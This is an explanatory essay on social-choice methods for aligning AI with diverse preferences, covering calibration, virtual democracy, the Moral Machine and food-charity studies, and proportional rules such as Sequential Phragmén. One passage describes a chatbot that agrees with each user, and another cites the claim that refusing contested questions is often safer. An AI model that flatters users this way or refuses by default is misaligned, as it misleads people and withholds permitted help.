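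If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would misrepresent the group. The fairness condition that Boehmer and colleagues use requires nine tenths of the words to go to the majority's view. The guarantee weakens gradually as errors in the language model's predictions and drafts grow. In tests on drug reviews and an online deliberation, their system represented participants better than four simpler methods.

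### Matching proportions without protecting welfare

Pairwise calibration alone does not guarantee any level of welfare. Suppose half of the users rank a, b, c, d and the other half rank d, c, b, a, so every comparison splits evenly. An ensemble that weights the rankings b, a, d, c and c, d, a, b equally is then perfectly calibrated. If the developer trains one policy on each ranking and picks between them at random, users get only b and c, which are nobody's favourites. If people care only about their favourites, everybody's utility is zero and the distortion is infinite. Training may well find a better ensemble, but calibration doesn't require it.

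Ranking compression can fail in a similar way. If four voters have different favourites and all rank c second, positional proportionality allows two rankings that both start with c.

Population-proportional alignment implies a weak guarantee on distortion. If every response's probability is at least α times its share of first choices, average utility is at least α times what choosing a random voter's favourite would provide. With five responses, choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of 4 under unit-sum utilities and α is at least 2/5, so population-proportional alignment has a distortion of at most 10. The rule of Kim and colleagues can do much better than this guarantee. In the earlier election with 99 different favourites and a shared second choice, it selects the second choice with a probability of almost one half, while choosing a random voter's favourite never selects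 it.

Blair and Larson's lottery has the strongest guarantee because the core concerns utilities directly, but that guarantee is only as reliable as the models that estimate those utilities. The guarantee for slates likewise depends on predicted ratings.

Methods that reproduce vote shares also reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose everybody prefers x to y by 0.1 and β = 5, so 62% of comparisons favour x. Both pairwise calibration and the proportional rule treat the other 38% as a real minority, and may give y 38% of the responses although nobody prefers it. The loss is small here, but it could be serious if 30% of annotators overlooked a dangerous error in a medical answer.

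### One user and one response

A user who asks one question usually gets one response. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones. If the model picks the length at random in these proportions, a random user gets the preferred length 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always giving short answers would satisfy 60%. Picking at random gives the minority some answers of the length they want, but it is inefficient if the model could ask users what they prefer. Over many questions, each user would at least get some suitable answers, and proportionality over time is easier to defend when one group must live with a series of decisions.

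Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues reply that drawing is only one way to use an ensemble and suggest it mainly for creative work. The system can also show responses from all the policies, combine them into one answer, or choose the policy that best matches a user's stated preferences. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies models that give several responses at once. With three independent draws in the example above, 94% of the majority and 78% of the minority would see at least one answer of the length they want, but they would have to read all three.

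A model can also match the population as a whole while serving every group in it poorly. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally sized groups, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that gives the first group A 20% of the time and the second group 80% matches the overall share of 50% exactly, but it reverses the two groups' choices.

The opposite problem arises if a chatbot agrees with each user. Across all users, its responses match the distribution of expressed opinions, but nobody encounters a view other than their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic model should also bring up reasonable disagreement within a conversation.

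### Views that may deserve no share

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to the goal of proportional representation. Very large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject. The paper counts well over two billion adults in countries where surveys find that most people reject LGBT people, and it also discusses domestic violence, caste segregation and corruption. A model that represents such views in proportion would endorse practices its developer condemns. The paper argues for an openly stated floor, based on factual accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law, that popular support could not override.

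Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a model less useful, and that answers that seem neutral can be biased. They propose removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and prove that this need not ruin calibration.

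That proof offers little protection in practice. Suppose the typical calibration gap is 10 points and the best single model disagrees with a random person on 16% of pairs, the lowest figure that the four datasets allow. In one version of the theorem, a model then counts as an outlier only if it disagrees on more than 88% of pairs, and removing the outliers could raise the typical gap to 60 points. A more basic problem is that the filter removes views for being unusual rather than harmful, so it would keep a cruel view that 40% of people hold and might remove a harmless one that hardly anybody shares.

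A floor therefore seems necessary, but it has to come from somewhere other than the vote shares. Suppose 50% of people hold one view, 20% a second, and 30% a view that the developer excludes. Proportional representation among the remaining views gives 71% to the first view and 29% to the second, and the excluded 30% have no claim under any of the fairness guarantees. Blair and Larson similarly liken their own restriction to certain statements to judging an election only by the candidates who ran.

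This gives whoever draws the line a lot of power. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that pluralistic methods still define which views are "in bounds" and may silence marginalised groups whose views fall outside the mainstream. It adds that some communities, particularly Indigenous ones, don't want developers to collect their opinions for training. A method that estimates group sizes from anonymous comparisons gives such a community no way to opt out as a group.

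## Virtual democracy with predicted votes

Some decisions come up too often, or too suddenly, for people to vote on each one. Virtual democracy replaces the voters with models of their preferences. Each participant judges some sample cases, and a learning algorithm uses the answers to build a model of that person's preferences. When a new case arises, the models predict how each participant would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings into a decision. In Blair and Larson's version for generated text, prompted language models stand in for the participants.

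### Crash dilemmas and 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. About 1.3 million visitors made 18 million choices. The system works like this:

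1. Describe each possible outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims, whether they are passengers and whether they are crossing legally.
2. For each voter, find the weights on these features that best explain the voter's choices.
3. Average the weights over all voters.
4. In a new dilemma, score each outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The car would use the scores only when it cannot avoid the dilemma by technical means and the law does not settle what to do.

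Averaging saves time, since a car can't run a million voter models in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that if the averaged model generates the ballots, Borda, plurality, Copeland and most other common rules all elect the outcome with the highest average score, so the choice among them doesn't matter. Because averaging could itself change the winner, they also compared the averaged model with a Borda vote among the individual voter models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two outcomes and in 95.1% of those with ten.

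Neither figure measures agreement with the people themselves, because nobody knows how they would have voted on the test dilemmas. The voter models are probably rough, since each has 23 weights and the average visitor made only about 14 choices.

Averaging also gives consistent voters more influence, because the voter models, like the Bradley–Terry model, treat consistent choices as strong preferences. If one voter spares the larger of two groups 98% of the time and another does so 69% of the time, the first voter's weight on group size is about four times the second's.

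### A food charity and its stakeholders

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees matched donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Over a year, a group of 23 employees, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations helped design an algorithm to do the matching.

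Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty rate, time since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers fitted a model to the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them chose the fitted model over their own rule to vote on their behalf.

The system combined the models' rankings using the Borda count, with votes weighted by role. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on role, and on average they gave 46% of it to employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three employees took part, so each had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation and eight times that of a donor. The system shows an employee the twelve highest-ranked recipients, and the employee makes the final choice.

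Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations, sending each one to the algorithm's top choice. The Gini index, which is 0 if all recipients get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Choosing recipients at random would have given 32. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. A replay can't show whether employees would have followed the suggestions or whether volunteers would have driven the routes. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system in the field next. Peters's *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* also lists proof-of-concept systems for kidney exchanges and for group decisions based on preferences that people state in ordinary language.

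### Why Borda withstands wrong predictions

The food project used Borda partly because of a result by Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They asked which voting rules usually give the same outcome with predicted rankings as with true ones. In their analysis, each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the voter's true ranking, and each pair of options in the wrong order makes a copy less likely by the same factor. Predictions therefore often swap adjacent options but rarely reverse options that are far apart. The food project's models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

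Kahng and colleagues prove that if option x beats option y by a moderate margin in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. A typical error moves an option only a few places on one ballot, which has little effect on the average. Rules that follow head-to-head majorities, such as Copeland's, don't have this protection.

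Suppose 540 of 1,000 voters rank x just above y, and the other 460 rank y five places above x. Predictions swap adjacent alternatives 10% of the time and almost never reverse a gap of five places. About 54 of the first group's 540 models then wrongly rank y above x, so y wins the predicted majority vote by about 514 to 486, even though most voters prefer x. Under Borda, y leads by 1,760 points with the true rankings and still leads with the predicted ones.

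The theorem assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the models use the same few features. One employee of the charity said that a computer will never know that somebody at a particular organisation loves peaches and makes pies with them. If that matters to all the voters, every model errs in the same direction, and adding voters doesn't correct the error.

### Ten wins out of ten

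A system that reproduces the result of a true vote is still unfair if the vote itself is unfair. Suppose 60% of participants want option A in each of ten cases and the other 40% want B. A majority vote chooses A all ten times, and so does Borda, which is the same as majority rule when there are two options. Averaging the voters' weights also chooses A every time if the two camps' weights are exact opposites. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) criticises the crash system on these grounds.

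Averaging is less harsh on the minority when the camps care about different things than when they want opposite things. Suppose the majority of a charity's voters look only at distance and the minority only at poverty, and that these two features vary independently with the same bell-shaped spread. The camps then disagree in half of all cases. With average weights of 0.6 on distance and 0.4 on poverty, the minority gets its way in about 37% of those disagreements, compared with none under a separate majority vote on each case. The minority's share falls towards zero as the camps' weights become more opposed.

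*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) presents a rule that applies one linear scoring formula to a sequence of decisions and aims for proportionality. The paper contrasts this with aggregating preferences separately for each decision, which can produce decisions that no single formula would.

### A rule that remembers who has won

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that take past decisions into account. Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Voters mark the options they approve in each round, and every decision places a total load of 1 on voters who approve it:

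1. Start all voters with a load of zero.
2. For each option, work out how to spread a load of 1 over its supporters so that the highest resulting load is as low as possible. Supporters who already carry a lot may get none.
3. Choose the option with the lowest such level, and update its supporters' loads.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

The table shows the first five rounds with six voters who always approve A and four who always approve B.

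| Round | Supporters' load if A wins | Supporters' load if B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | A |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/4 | B |
| 3 | 2/6 | 2/4 | A |
| 4 | 3/6 | 2/4 | A, by tie-break |
| 5 | 4/6 | 2/4 | B |

All ten voters now have a load of 1/2, so the pattern repeats. Over ten rounds, A wins six times and B four times. The average voter likes 5.2 of the decisions, compared with 6 under majority rule.

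Chandak and colleagues prove a general guarantee for groups of voters who agree, without anyone having to list the groups in advance. If a group makes up a share α of the voters and has an option that all its members approve in each of k rounds, then at least αk decisions, rounded down, each have the approval of at least one member. A group of 40% that agrees in all ten rounds gets at least four such decisions, and one that agrees in only five gets at least two.

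The example shows how the proof works. Suppose B had won at most three of the ten rounds. Its four supporters would have a total load of at most 3, so one more win for B would never have required a load above (3 + 1)/4 = 1 each. Because the rule picks the lowest level, it would never have raised the load of A's supporters above 1. Six voters with a load of at most 1 each can carry at most six decisions, but A would have won at least seven, so B must have won at least four rounds.

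One weakness of the guarantee is that a different member of the group may approve each decision. In another of their examples, with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters all approve c in every round. The rule instead alternates between a and b, and each of the six approves only one of these, so each approves five decisions. A stronger condition would require at least one of them to approve six.

Two other rules do better on this point but need more information:

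- **Proportional approval voting** counts a voter's first liked decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the sequence with the highest total. It always meets the stronger condition, but it needs all the ballots in advance.
- **The Method of Equal Shares** gives all voters the same budget, from which supporters pay for each decision. It needs to know only the number of rounds, and it meets the stronger condition for groups that agree in every round.

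Both rules also give A six wins and B four. But the Method of Equal Shares gives A the first six, because A has more supporters to split the price. B wins only after A's supporters run out of money, and a minority might reasonably object to waiting that long. Chandak and colleagues cite a later proof that no rule can always meet the stronger condition without seeing future ballots, so no rule can guarantee it when cases arrive one at a time.

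No proportional rule of this kind is strategyproof. Under Sequential Phragmén, a voter who hides their support for an option that will win anyway takes on no load for it and has more influence later. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely in virtual democracy, because each model votes in many cases that its owner can't foresee. This argument is weaker if some options are popular in nearly every case.

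### Tests on elections and country models

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, treating each contest or ballot measure as one round. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more equally among voters than choosing the most approved option in each round, and it hardly lowered average satisfaction.

They then returned to the Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had answered too few questions to train accurate models, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. In each of 100 dilemmas, every model voted for the option it ranked highest out of 100. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country.

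That single model made the same choice as a plurality vote in 84% of the dilemmas, though one might expect it to blend the countries' views in proportion. The proportional rules agreed with the model less often. They also made the countries' satisfaction more equal and raised it for the country at the 25th percentile.

The researchers generated dilemmas on which the countries disagreed, because their models vote very similarly on random ones. The benefit in everyday use could therefore be much smaller. The study also measures satisfaction as agreement with a country's model, and using one model per country hides all disagreement within each country.

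### Language models as voters

Peters suggests using the same approach to merge the outputs of several language models. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token and approves those with a probability above some threshold. Sequential Phragmén picks one, and the models then vote on the next one. A committee could use this to draft a compromise document, with one model instructed to argue for each member. Peters also hopes that voting would reduce false statements, since models that invent facts will probably invent different ones, though majority rule may work better for that.

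He acknowledges several obstacles. A model with little weight may lose control of its argument mid-sentence. Voting on whole sentences avoids this, but two models will rarely propose the same sentence, so there would be little agreement. Models also adapt to the text so far, so one instructed to use emojis may stop voting for them after hundreds of tokens without any. Running several models also costs at least several times as much as running one.

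Proportionality measured in tokens may also be the wrong goal. Every model approves of words like "the" in the right place, so a text can contain a model's full share of approved tokens and still hardly reflect its point of view.

Peters's proposal for RLHF treats each prompt as a round. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, emojis always lose when each prompt is decided by a separate majority vote. A proportional rule that takes into account the same raters' answers across prompts would favour emojis on about 40% of prompts. Developers would need to record which rater gave which answer.

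Peters warns that proportionality might be lost later in training. A single reward model would lose it, because plain text would get the higher reward and training without a distance limit would then remove emojis altogether. Keeping the 60–40 split would require something like the ensembles of reward models in the previous section. Peters adds that raters' answers mix taste with judgments of fact, and it is unclear what proportionality should mean for judgments of fact.

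### Unstable preferences and uneven predictions

A model trained last year may not represent what someone thinks today. In the food project, opinions changed during the study. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a scoring rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

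How people are asked also affects the preferences they express. The rule one employee wrote herself gave priority to poverty and income, while the model fitted to her comparisons gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time. She chose the fitted model because she found it more realistic. Lee and colleagues respond that building a model helps people work out what they believe, and they want to let participants update their models at any time. That seems a good answer for a few dozen committed stakeholders, but most visitors to a website will never return to correct their model.

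Predictions can also be less accurate for some people than for others. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models in the food project matched people's own choices between 56% and 94% of the time. The average was 92% for the two employees and 77% for the five volunteers. These groups are too small to generalise from, but such gaps could change who wins. Suppose 55 people want A and 45 want B, and the models are right 60% of the time for A's supporters and 90% of the time for B's. On average, A then gets 55 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.1 = 37.5 predicted votes and B gets 62.5, so B wins.

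Predictions become more accurate when people answer more comparisons or can choose a handwritten rule. For the volunteer whose fitted model was right 56% of the time, the handwritten rule was right 80% of the time. When asking more questions is impractical, a developer can assume that voters resemble one another and use everybody's answers to improve each model. Noothigattu and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on the Moral Machine data. But it pulls each model towards the typical voter, which may misrepresent people with unusual views.

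### A prediction is not consent

Even a perfect prediction of someone's vote would not mean that they had agreed to vote. Visitors who answered the survey on the Moral Machine website were not choosing a policy for cars. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the website's purpose was to understand how people make ethical decisions, and that they realised only later that they could also use the data to automate such decisions.

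The food project has a better claim to its participants' consent, because they volunteered, inspected their models and knew what the models would do. One participant rejected a fitted model that matched 90% of his answers in favour of a handwritten rule that matched 76%, because he thought that policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case judgments.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, and staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people affected by an AI system could elect representatives or delegate their say to somebody they trust. Unlike a model, a human delegate can ask questions about an unexpected case and answer for the decision afterwards.

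Other critics doubt that votes can settle moral questions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a machine trained on Moral Machine answers would adopt the respondents' biases. It also argues that leaving out features such as race is itself an ethical choice, which the data cannot justify. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using trolley-style dilemmas to test whether a system decides morally.

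Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have not agreed on principles that would settle every case. They propose adding ethical and legal principles over time and using votes only for cases these principles don't settle. This limits what a vote can decide, but someone still has to choose the principles and the features.

### Which guarantees survive prediction

A proportional rule's guarantee applies to the models' votes rather than to the preferences of the people they represent. Suppose 40 of 100 people want B in all ten cases, and each prediction is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 14 of the 40 models then vote for B every time, so the theorem guarantees this group one decision instead of four. The group would probably do much better in practice, because about 42 of the 100 models favour B in each case. The guarantee also counts every decision equally,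 so a group can get its full share by winning trivial cases while losing the one it cares about most. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance as an extension.

Kahng and colleagues' theorem shows that Borda usually gives the same order with predicted rankings as with true ones, but it doesn't guarantee high average welfare. Borda's distortion under unit-sum utilities is unbounded even when every ranking is correct. Borda has much better bounds under Bradley–Terry noise, but they don't carry over directly because they assume errors that depend on differences in utility, while the errors in Kahng and colleagues' analysis depend on positions in the ranking.

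The Stable Lottery Rule loses its guarantee more gradually. Its proof uses the ballots only to limit how many voters prefer the best alternative to the whole committee. Suppose there are 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives, the best alternative has welfare 500, and the models miss an average of 100 voters who have this preference. The same proof then guarantees an expected welfare of (500 − 100)/20 = 20 instead of 25, so the ratio of the best alternative's welfare to the guaranteed welfare rises from 20 to 25. Even if every prediction is wrong, the half of the rule that ignores the ballots keeps the distortion to at most 2m, which is 200 here. These bounds cover single decisions, and none of the studies above bounds the welfare lost when a proportional rule makes a series of decisions from predicted votes.
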